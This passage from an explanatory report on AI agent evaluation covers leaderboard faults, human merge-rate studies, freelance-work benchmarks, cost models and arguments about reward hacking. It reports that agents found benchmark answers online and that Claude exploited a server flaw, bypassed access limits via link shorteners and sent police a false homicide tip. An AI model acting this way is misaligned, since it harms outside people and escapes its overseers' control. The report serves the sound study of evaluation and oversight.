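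Limits on time and steps are also part of the configuration. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can set up software for deployment, such limits ended 103 of the 313 unsuccessful trials. In 38 of those, the software had already passed checks showing that it could be built and was ready to run. Higher limits might have turned some of these failures into passes, at a higher cost.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

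Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to make such comparisons fairer. HAL ran nine models on nine benchmarks, using common software to run the tests and record costs. The 21,730 trials cost about $40,000. Before HAL, only two of the benchmarks had been run with the same agent harness on four or more of these models.

Higher spending often improved accuracy very little. On a benchmark of website tasks, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and another $171, yet their accuracy differed by only two points. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini matched GPT-5's score of 30% at about a fifth of the cost. The most expensive run offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks.

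The researchers also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort brought no improvement in 21 of them. In their abstract, the researchers describe this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which goes too far because the 21 include ties. If effort had no effect, chance would produce an equal or lower score in at least half of the comparisons. Some of the tests were also small. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, so the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 14 points. The result is good evidence that more reasoning doesn't always help, but weak evidence that it harms accuracy. It may also be out of date, since higher effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score on Humanity's First Exam from 35.3% to 67.6%.

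HAL also used a language model to search the agents' transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, and the researchers checked a sample of the model's findings by hand. In eight cases, agents on a web-research benchmark found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The search also showed that one harness for τ-bench included test tasks among its worked examples, so the researchers withdrew its results.

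### Errors that leave no trace in the score

HAL's software had faults that its developers had missed. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated results on HAL and τ²-bench from their public records, without running any agent. Liu found four problems, none of which had produced an implausible score.

The first concerned a comparison between two harnesses on τ-bench's airline tasks. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, while Generalist was meant for many kinds of work. Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks that involved looking up or changing database records. But τ-bench's grader runs only after the agent calls a tool to end the conversation or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often sent a last message and quit before either happened, and HAL then recorded the trial as a failure even though the grader had never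 run. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's trials but only 51% of Generalist's.

When Liu graded the missing trials by the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that only required reading the database. τ-bench's leniency towards agents that change nothing applies to these tasks too, so not all the extra passes prove good work, although Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule. Generalist also improved on tasks that required changing the database, from 28% to 33%, and it had made the required change in all 23 of those extra passes.

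After the correction, Generalist still trailed the other harness on seven of nine models. Kapoor and colleagues had also found that specialised harnesses did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench, and Liu did not regrade those comparisons.

HAL's cost figures had a different fault. Two pieces of software, one inside the other, each recorded the same model call, and HAL added both records together. This exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs but left 46 unaffected, so it distorted comparisons between agents. The leaderboard listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Liu's check did not include the website benchmark on which costs had differed ninefold. If the fault had doubled only the larger cost there, the true ratio would be closer to five.

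The stored records of what agents did were also unreliable. τ-bench's grader carries out the correct actions itself to work out what the final database should be. HAL saved these actions in the same list as the agent's, so anyone using the list to study an agent's behaviour would credit it with actions the grader took. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the list showed the complete correct sequence.

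The largest error arose when Liu used τ²-bench's own command to regrade old trials with newer software. To identify trials in which the agent worked without a customer, the command looked for one particular agent name, but four files from the telecom domain used a slightly different one. The software therefore rebuilt their test environments without some of the tools, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The command printed warnings about individual tool calls but still returned a score. The fault appeared in Liu's regrading and had not necessarily affected the public leaderboard.

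Valid fixes to a benchmark can also change its rankings. When τ²-bench's developers fixed the grading of banking tasks, they announced that old and new scores were not comparable. The fix moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

HAL's maintainers reproduced the three faults in their records and published warnings within five weeks, though they had not recalculated the costs by early November. Liu's first report also contained an error, missing 73 trials that the grader had examined, because Liu looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record.

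Two leaderboards can't show how common such faults are, but *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) provides some evidence from elsewhere. It describes a check of 76 places where an evaluation's software handled errors. The software concealed the error in 24 of them. Many of these were harmless, but a few could change how a trial ran or hide a crash.

### What a published score must state

A reader can't interpret "the refund agent scored 80%" without knowing how the testers obtained the figure. A usable report might contain the following:

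| Information | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort and dates of the runs |
| Agent harness | Version, tools, memory settings, and limits on steps, time and spending |
| Sample | 100 tasks with five trials each, and how the tasks are related |
| Score and margin | 80%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 86% |
| Consistency | The agent passed all five trials on 58 tasks |
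| Graded share | The grader examined 496 of 500 trials; the other four crashed and count as failures |
| Grader | Versions of the grading software and task data, with known error rates |
| Cost | Average cost per task, counting each model call once |

The interval in this example is wider than the formula for 500 unrelated tasks would give, because there are only 100 different tasks. The report should also explain how it treats crashes, refusals and trials that run out of time. On Humanity's First Exam, counting Claude Opus 5.5's refusals as failures lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting refusals this way is reasonable when the questions are harmless, but readers need to know about it.

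Several of these entries would have exposed the faults in HAL and τ²-bench. Liu points out that a label such as "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have stopped readers from drawing conclusions about the Generalist harness. Comparing the total cost with the cost of the outermost calls would have revealed the doubling. A limit on failed tool calls during regrading would have kept the telecom scores from appearing. Each check needs only a few lines of code.

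Developers should also publish the result of every trial, so that others can compare two agents task by task. They should record whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took each action. If they change the grader, they should list the results that changed or keep old and new scores apart, as τ²-bench has done since version 2.0. They should also include corrections in the downloadable data, because someone who has already copied the records may never see a warning on the website.

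## Why a benchmark score may not predict performance in production

Even if a shop grades its refund agent accurately, rules out cheating and runs thousands of trials, the agent may do much worse with customers than it did in the test, in which case the score lacks external validity. Customers may bring different problems, expect things that nobody wrote down, or change their minds halfway through. The score can also be too low, because in real work a colleague can correct the agent's mistakes before they affect customers.

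### The mix of tasks

An overall score depends on how many tasks of each kind a test contains. Suppose the shop's agent has these success rates:

| Kind of refund | Success rate | Share of test | Share of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order, no dispute | 95% | 70% | 40% |
| One item from a discounted order | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Disputed damage | 40% | 10% | 30% |

The agent scores 84.5% on the test but succeeds with only 71% of customers. A team that knows the success rate *p*<sub>*k*</sub> for each kind of request can correct for this by calculating Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*p*<sub>*k*</sub>, where *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is that kind's share of real requests. The correction fails for any kind of request missing from the test, because its success rate is unknown.

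Public benchmarks leave out much real-world work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work of all 1,016 occupations in a US government database. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to fields of work and to skills. GPT-5's classifications matched people's about 90% of the time on a set of 90 tasks.

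The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics (mostly programming), a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the examples involved management and 0.3% involved law, although people do 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks on computers, so agents could plausibly attempt them. Many tasks required finding information or working with a computer, but very few required dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job.

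Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to specify and check. They acknowledge that programming ability can help with other kinds of work. They counted tasks, but the number of tasks in a benchmark is an imperfect measure of its influence. GDPval, a test of professional work, has only 220 tasks but covers more fields and skills than any other benchmark in the study. SWE-bench has more than ten times as many tasks but covers few fields or skills.

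National employment figures matter for forecasting AI's effect on jobs, but a company choosing an agent should care about its own work. The emphasis on programming may help a software company, but a law firm has much less relevant evidence. Even a benchmark in the right field may cover only parts of the job, since 27% of the tasks in the study required only one skill.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

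Tests omit some requirements because everyone in the workplace takes them for granted. In software projects, maintainers enforce many of these requirements when they review each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it into the project's code. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches written by agents for SWE-bench Verified.

METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, which are three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks; 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's automatic tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from five models, the oldest an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether to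 merge it, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being ready.

Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch.

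After this adjustment, the merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's averages imply approximately this breakdown of the agents' attempts, before any adjustment and assuming that every merged patch counted as nearly ready:

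| Result of an attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| The maintainer would merge the patch | 21% |
| The maintainer wants changes, but the patch is more than 80% of the way there | 11% |
| The patch passes the tests but needs more work than that | 24% |
| The patch fails the tests | 44% |

The maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests. Some patches were poor code, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the reported problem. A patch that passes without fixing the problem reveals a gap in the tests, which is a grader error. Poor code that works is a problem of external validity, because the tests were not meant to check style. The 24 points therefore combine both kinds of error.

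As models improved, the mix of reasons for failure changed. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR treated the 68% as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the gap look too wide. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code.

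METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches used to check this assumption included a valid solution for only one of 27 issues. This supports the assumption, but the sample is too small to establish how often SWE-bench's flawed tests reject valid solutions.

METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The difference in growth was not significant at the usual 5% level, shrank when the analysis included only the leading model of each period, and reversed in scikit-learn.

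All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better. The agents had only one attempt at each task and got no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the style problems.

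### Questions, revisions and untidy systems

A maintainer who dislikes a patch can ask for a shorter version or point to the project's style guide. If one such comment had made every nearly finished patch in METR's study acceptable, the unadjusted merge rate would have risen from 21% to 32%. That is still well below the share of attempts that passed the tests, which was 56%, but it suggests that an agent can contribute more than a single unaided attempt shows.

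Real work can also be harder than the test because an agent may need to ask questions. It has to notice that information is missing, ask the right person and understand the reply. For example, a customer who writes "the blue one arrived broken" may have ordered two blue items. Test designers usually remove such ambiguity because it makes grading unfair, as OpenAI's reviewers did when they excluded vaguely described problems from SWE-bench Verified. The remaining tasks test programming better, but they barely test whether an agent knows when to ask.

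A similar conflict arises over the systems in which agents work. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to clear all leftover data between trials, but a real billing database is full of it. It may hold duplicate accounts, abandoned refunds, and orders that use an old numbering system. The refund tool may change, or another employee may edit an order while the agent is reading it. An agent that has only worked in clean copies of such systems has never had to recover from these problems.

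The study of occupations has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues distinguish between the number of steps in a task, how much the steps depend on one another, and the uncertainty caused by changing conditions. They mainly measured the number of steps, because the other two are hard to estimate from a benchmark's task descriptions.

The number of steps alone made a large difference to agents' success rates, which dropped sharply on longer tasks even in software engineering, where agents did best. An agent's autonomy can be defined as the largest number of steps a task can have while the agent still meets the success rate the user requires. If a shop requires 90% and the agent completes 96% of three-step tasks, 92% of five-step tasks and 70% of eight-step tasks, the shop should trust it with five steps. A company whose jobs are longer than the benchmark's tasks should therefore expect a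 lower success rate, or divide the jobs into smaller pieces.

### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to test agents on complete jobs that somebody once paid for. It contains 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including product design, architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

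The agent receives the brief and the files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. Each judges whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work, and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which a majority of evaluators judge that the agent succeeded.

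Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes for each project, but found that work, especially design work, could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards. They therefore asked evaluators for an overall judgement, which lets them penalise an ugly logo without first defining what makes a logo ugly.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. These projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent supplied an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. Others drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketches. The rare successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data visualisation.

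Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high reasoning effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain so large an increase, because the researchers keep 230 of the projects private and none of the descriptions appear in web searches.

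The index captures several things that SWE-bench lacks. The jobs are long and varied, the client's unstated standards count, and the evaluators can reject work for any good reason. But it still omits much of what freelancers do:

- **Dealing with people.** The researchers excluded projects that required conversation with the client, such as tutoring, and those that required a team, such as project management.
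- **Working out what the client wants.** The professional who had done the job supplied the brief and files, and the researchers asked for clarification where they needed it. A real client's first message is often less complete.
- **Revising.** The agent delivers once, whereas a client who dislikes a logo can usually ask for another.
- **Work that is hard to grade.** The researchers excluded search-engine optimisation because the results take too long to appear, and back-end programming because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform. The final projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

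Human freelancers might also score below 100% on the benchmark that produced the 41.3% score. The original professional's work passes by definition because it is the standard of comparison, but a second professional given the same brief might fall short of it. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had once merged. Without a similar figure for second attempts by freelancers, it is hard to know how far the best agents are from ordinary human performance.

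The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because agreement was easy when almost every deliverable was a failure. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and an agent that succeeds on two projects in five produces far more borderline cases.

*JobBench* (2026), another test of workplace tasks, criticises the Remote Labor Index and similar benchmarks for choosing work mainly by its economic value, which focuses the results on replacing people. An employee may want help with the tedious parts of a job, and an agent's success on complete projects is a poor guide to whether it can provide that help. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on employment, proposes testing whole workflows and teams, including agents that work under a manager who checks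 their output.

### Cost, delay and rare errors

An agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using if failures are cheap to detect. Suppose a client tries the agent first and hires a freelancer only if the agent's work is unacceptable. Let *a* be the cost of the agent's attempt, *v* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that it is acceptable, and *h* the freelancer's price. The expected cost is

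*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)·*h*,

which is less than *h* whenever *a* + *v* < *p*·*h*. For a $200 project, an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time saves money if the attempt and the check together cost less than $82.60. At the 2.5% success rate of 2025, the limit was $5.

The costs of running the agent and checking its work can erase the margin. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. An attempt that uses 5 million input tokens and half a million output tokens costs $60. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, which would cost $11.40 at $60 an hour. The total of $71.40 leaves a saving of about $11. Anthropic also offers a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. A client who used it would spend $131.40 on the attempt and the check, and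 would lose money on average by trying the agent first.

Real clients would probably need longer than the evaluators to check the work, because the evaluators had a professional's version to compare it with. A failed attempt also delays the project, which may matter more than the money if there is a deadline.

The Remote Labor Index has its own measure of savings, called *autoflation*. It is the percentage by which the cost of all the projects falls if the client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one:

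1 − Σ min(*h*, *a*) / Σ *h*.

When the agent's work is unacceptable, the formula treats *a* as infinite, so the client pays the freelancer. This is a reasonable way to track the price of a fixed collection of work over time. But it overestimates a client's savings, because it assumes the client knows in advance which projects the agent will complete, and it leaves out the cost of checking the work and of every failed attempt.

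These calculations assume that a failure produces no value but does no harm, so they leave out rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent saves $2 on every refund but occasionally makes a mistake that costs $5,000. It loses money overall if it makes that mistake more than once in 2,500 refunds.

An ordinary benchmark is far too small to detect such a rate. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 500 trials without a serious mistake, the rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would cost the shop an average of $30 per refund. The shop would need about 7,500 such trials to show that the rate was below one in 2,500. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of refund in the test, and serious mistakes often come from unusual circumstances that nobody thought to include.

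### Evidence that scores track usefulness

Benchmark scores are still informative, even though they differ from performance on real work. In METR's study, newer models generally passed more tests and also wrote more patches that maintainers would merge. The study contradicts the idea that a 60% pass rate means an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues, but METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

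The Remote Labor Index provides further support. In 2025, when every agent failed almost every project, Mazeika and colleagues still ranked the agents by asking evaluators which of two deliverables came closer to meeting the brief. Newer models generally ranked higher. The later rise to 41.3% came as scores on many other benchmarks also rose steeply. If those scores had reflected only memorised answers and exploited graders, we would not expect agents to have improved so much at unpublished freelance projects.

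This evidence is strongest for large differences over time. Almost any two measures of AI will rise together over a year in which models improve at everything, so this correlation does little to help a buyer choose between two current models. In METR's results, three agents with similar scores differed in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, and the maintainers would have noticed the difference.

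A model can score very differently on different benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games with the harness adapted to it, but succeeded on about a fifth of the freelance projects. Success in a closed game with a clear goal may indicate general ability, but it is a poor predictor of how many clients would be satisfied with the model's work.

The value of human supervision is also uncertain. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they used AI, even though leading models could then resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. Reading and repairing mediocre code takes time, and a developer who knows the project well may write the fix faster. The result applies to much weaker models than today's, but it shows that a company can't assume programmers who correct an agent's work will get more out of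 it than its benchmark score suggests. The company has to measure how long its own staff take with the agent and without it.

### The price of realism

If clean, artificial tasks predict poorly, evaluators can instead test agents on real work in real systems, but this takes more money and labor. Mazeika and colleagues collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers, at an average price of $41 each, to obtain their final set. If three evaluators each spend 11.4 minutes on each of 240 deliverables, grading one agent takes about 137 hours of work. A SWE-bench run needs no human grading, so a team can repeat it after every change to its agent.

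Realistic tests are also harder to reproduce. Live websites change and real customers cannot repeat a conversation word for word, so a lower score next month may have nothing to do with the agent. A saved copy of a website doesn't change, but it slowly becomes less like the site customers use.

The most serious harm is to people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unauthorised action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but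 briefed the White House and notified each agency.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide through the department's website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The tip could have wasted an investigator's time, whereas on a copy of the website it would have been a useful discovery about the model's behaviour.

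Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The suspension is meant to last until the company can guarantee control of its agents (Europa Press, 2026, *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*). This protects outsiders, but it also removes the conditions in which the problems appeared. An agent that behaves well on a copied website may behave differently on the open internet, where it can find services missing from the copy, such as a link shortener.

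Safeguards can let testers restore some of the realism. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The testers then can't learn whether the agent would have finished the task. They have to report those trials separately, because counting them as ordinary failures would make an agent that the safeguard stopped look like one that couldn't do the work.

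## The argument that no evaluation system can be perfect

A team can repair a faulty grader, replace leaked tasks, isolate the tests from the agent and make the work more realistic. There are five arguments that the evaluation system would still be imperfect after all of these fixes. The two that rest on mathematical theorems are not the strongest.

An evaluation system is *perfect* if, before release and at an affordable cost, it correctly judges whether the agent will behave acceptably in each case the agent will meet, and those judgments stay correct. For the online shop, this would mean knowing before launch which future customers, if any, the refund agent will treat unacceptably.

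Dropping any one condition makes the problem easier. If the verdict could come after release, the shop could wait for complaints. If cost didn't matter, staff could rehearse millions of conversations. If the verdict didn't have to cover every case, a good estimate of the success rate would be enough. If it didn't have to stay correct as things changed, the shop could ignore next year's products and frauds.

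The verdict also has to be right because of the evaluation, not by luck. An evaluator that approves every agent without testing is right whenever the agent is flawless, but it would also approve a bad one. The dispute is therefore about whether any method can guarantee the right verdict.

### What a clean test record allows

A team can run only finitely many trials, and an agent in open use will meet cases that differ from all of them. Success in one case does not logically imply success in another. An agent can therefore pass every test and still fail later, and statistics can be used to calculate how many later failures are consistent with a perfect test record.

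Suppose the agent fails a fraction *p* of requests, and the team draws *n* independent trials from the same mix of requests. The chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual 95% standard, the team can rule out a failure rate only if that rate would produce *n* straight successes less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, which is the limit used earlier for rare, expensive mistakes.

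| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The agent may never fail, but the record can't exclude these rates. Even the last row leaves one possible failure, which a perfect verdict would have to exclude. To exclude any rate that would produce more than 0.05 expected failures in 100,000 refunds, the shop would need six million clean trials, sixty times the number of refunds it wanted the agent to handle. At ten cents a trial, that would cost $600,000.

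These figures depend on real customers behaving like those in the test and not looking for weaknesses. A customer who finds a message that makes the agent pay twice will probably send it again and may tell other people. A flaw that affected one request in 10,000 during testing could then affect many more.

The argument has a gap, however, because it assumes that evaluators can only observe an agent's behaviour. Trials alone can't provide certainty about untested cases, but inspecting the program sometimes can. If the code of the payment tool rejects every amount above $100, a programmer who reads that line knows, without testing either amount, that the tool will reject a request for $101 or $1 million.

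### Rice's theorem and the universal checker

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on the program's behaviour and not on how its code is written. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. "Never issues an unauthorised refund" meets both conditions. "Has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not semantic, and a checker can decide it by counting the lines.

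The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever issues an unauthorised refund. For any program *A* and input *i*, one can write a new agent that first runs *A* on *i* in isolation and then issues an unauthorised refund. This agent issues the refund if *A* finishes and never reaches that step if *A* runs forever, so the checker's verdict on the agent would show whether *A* finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for all programs and inputs, so the checker can't exist.

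Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They imagine a verifier that reads any model's code and decides whether all the model's outputs will be acceptable. They then describe a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

The argument concerns a checker that must answer correctly for *every* program, so it does not show that any particular agent is impossible to verify. Programmers routinely prove properties of individual programs, and they can write programs in a form that makes proofs easier. A checker may also answer "don't know". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a sufficiently expressive verifier must either miss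 some genuine safety guarantees or issue false ones. A verifier that misses some guarantees is inconvenient, but all the guarantees it issues can still be correct.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from judging a single bounded run. A refund conversation limited to ten turns will end, and the shop can then check the billing database.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops. If its input is *L* bits long, the problem is decidable in principle, because a tester could try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. But trying them all is infeasible even for a message of 40 characters, which takes 320 bits at eight bits per character and so gives about 10<sup>96</sup> possible inputs.

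Cleverer methods may do better in particular cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that verification is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method handles every instance in a reasonable time. It also notes that such results describe the worst case, and that some restricted systems or properties may be easier to verify.

Melo and colleagues propose building the guarantee into the system instead of looking for it afterwards. Software checks each output against a rule before releasing it, and substitutes a harmless response if the output breaks the rule. The shop could block any refund above $100 or to a card that wasn't used for the order, whatever the model did. Melo and colleagues recognise that this works only for rules that somebody can write as a program. A fair reading of the refund policy is hard to program, unlike a limit on the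 amount.

The theorem therefore rules out a universal certifier, but a shop with one agent doesn't need one. The number of possible conversations is a much bigger obstacle for the shop than undecidability.

### Goodhart's law and the gameable score

An evaluation measures a proxy for what the team really wants. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a proxy tends to become misleading once people optimise for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the law to a 1975 paper by Goodhart on British monetary policy. One of its examples is universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

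They also ask when a proxy is safe from this problem. In their framework, a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let *J*<sub>1</sub>(*π*) be the average true reward from following policy *π*, and *J*<sub>2</sub>(*π*) the average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies *π* and *π*′ such that

*J*<sub>1</sub>(*π*) < *J*<sub>1</sub>(*π*′) and *J*<sub>2</sub>(*π*) > *J*<sub>2</sub>(*π*′).

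In other words, switching from *π*′ to *π* improves the score and makes the real result worse.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives some unequal results the same score, but it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

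The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every time scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the agent's possible policies include an *open set*, which means that from some policy it can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction. If the proxy and the true reward each distinguish between at least some policies, then the proxy is hackable unless it ranks all the policies in exactly the same order as the true reward. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

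An agent's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. The average for each reward function therefore increases in one fixed direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises the average for one and lowers it for the other, and an open set allows small steps in every direction.

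With only finitely many policies, by contrast, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem. If the frequencies do lie on one line, two rewards that rank the policies differently can only rank them in opposite orders. The result is of little practical help because finding the proxy may require already knowing the true reward. The proof starts from the true reward and alters it until two policies of different value tie.

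Hackability also doesn't mean that hacking will occur. It requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and an agent may never find it. Researchers have measured very different cheating rates among models, which is consistent with this. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts strange policies that would do great good while scoring badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under a chosen base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict and proves that, under its assumptions, its repaired rewards avoid hacking in this sense. A proxy can thus be hackable in the strict sense and still be worth optimising.

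Goodhart's law therefore matters most when a team trains on a score or selects by it. Picking the highest score introduces an upward bias even when no agent cheats. If a team tests 20 equally good versions of its agent, and each score has a standard error of two percentage points, the highest score will on average be about 3.7 points above the true rate. Testing the winner on fresh tasks would remove this bias. The theorem does not imply that a score is inaccurate for an agent that nobody has optimised for it.

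### Standards that people dispute and revise

A perfect evaluation system would correctly judge whether an agent is acceptable, which requires a settled standard of acceptability. People who grade AI outputs often disagree about the standard, and some change their minds about it while grading.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) describes a study of nine practitioners building automatic checks for a language model. The model had to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes and used a tool that suggested criteria and selected checks that matched their grades.

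Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had a rule that everything extracted must be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke it, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also said twice that they had given a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier ones. Shankar and colleagues use the term *criteria drift* for this problem, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover some of those criteria only by grading.

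Participants also meant different things by the same words. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both a check for the hashtag character, which satisfied only the second.

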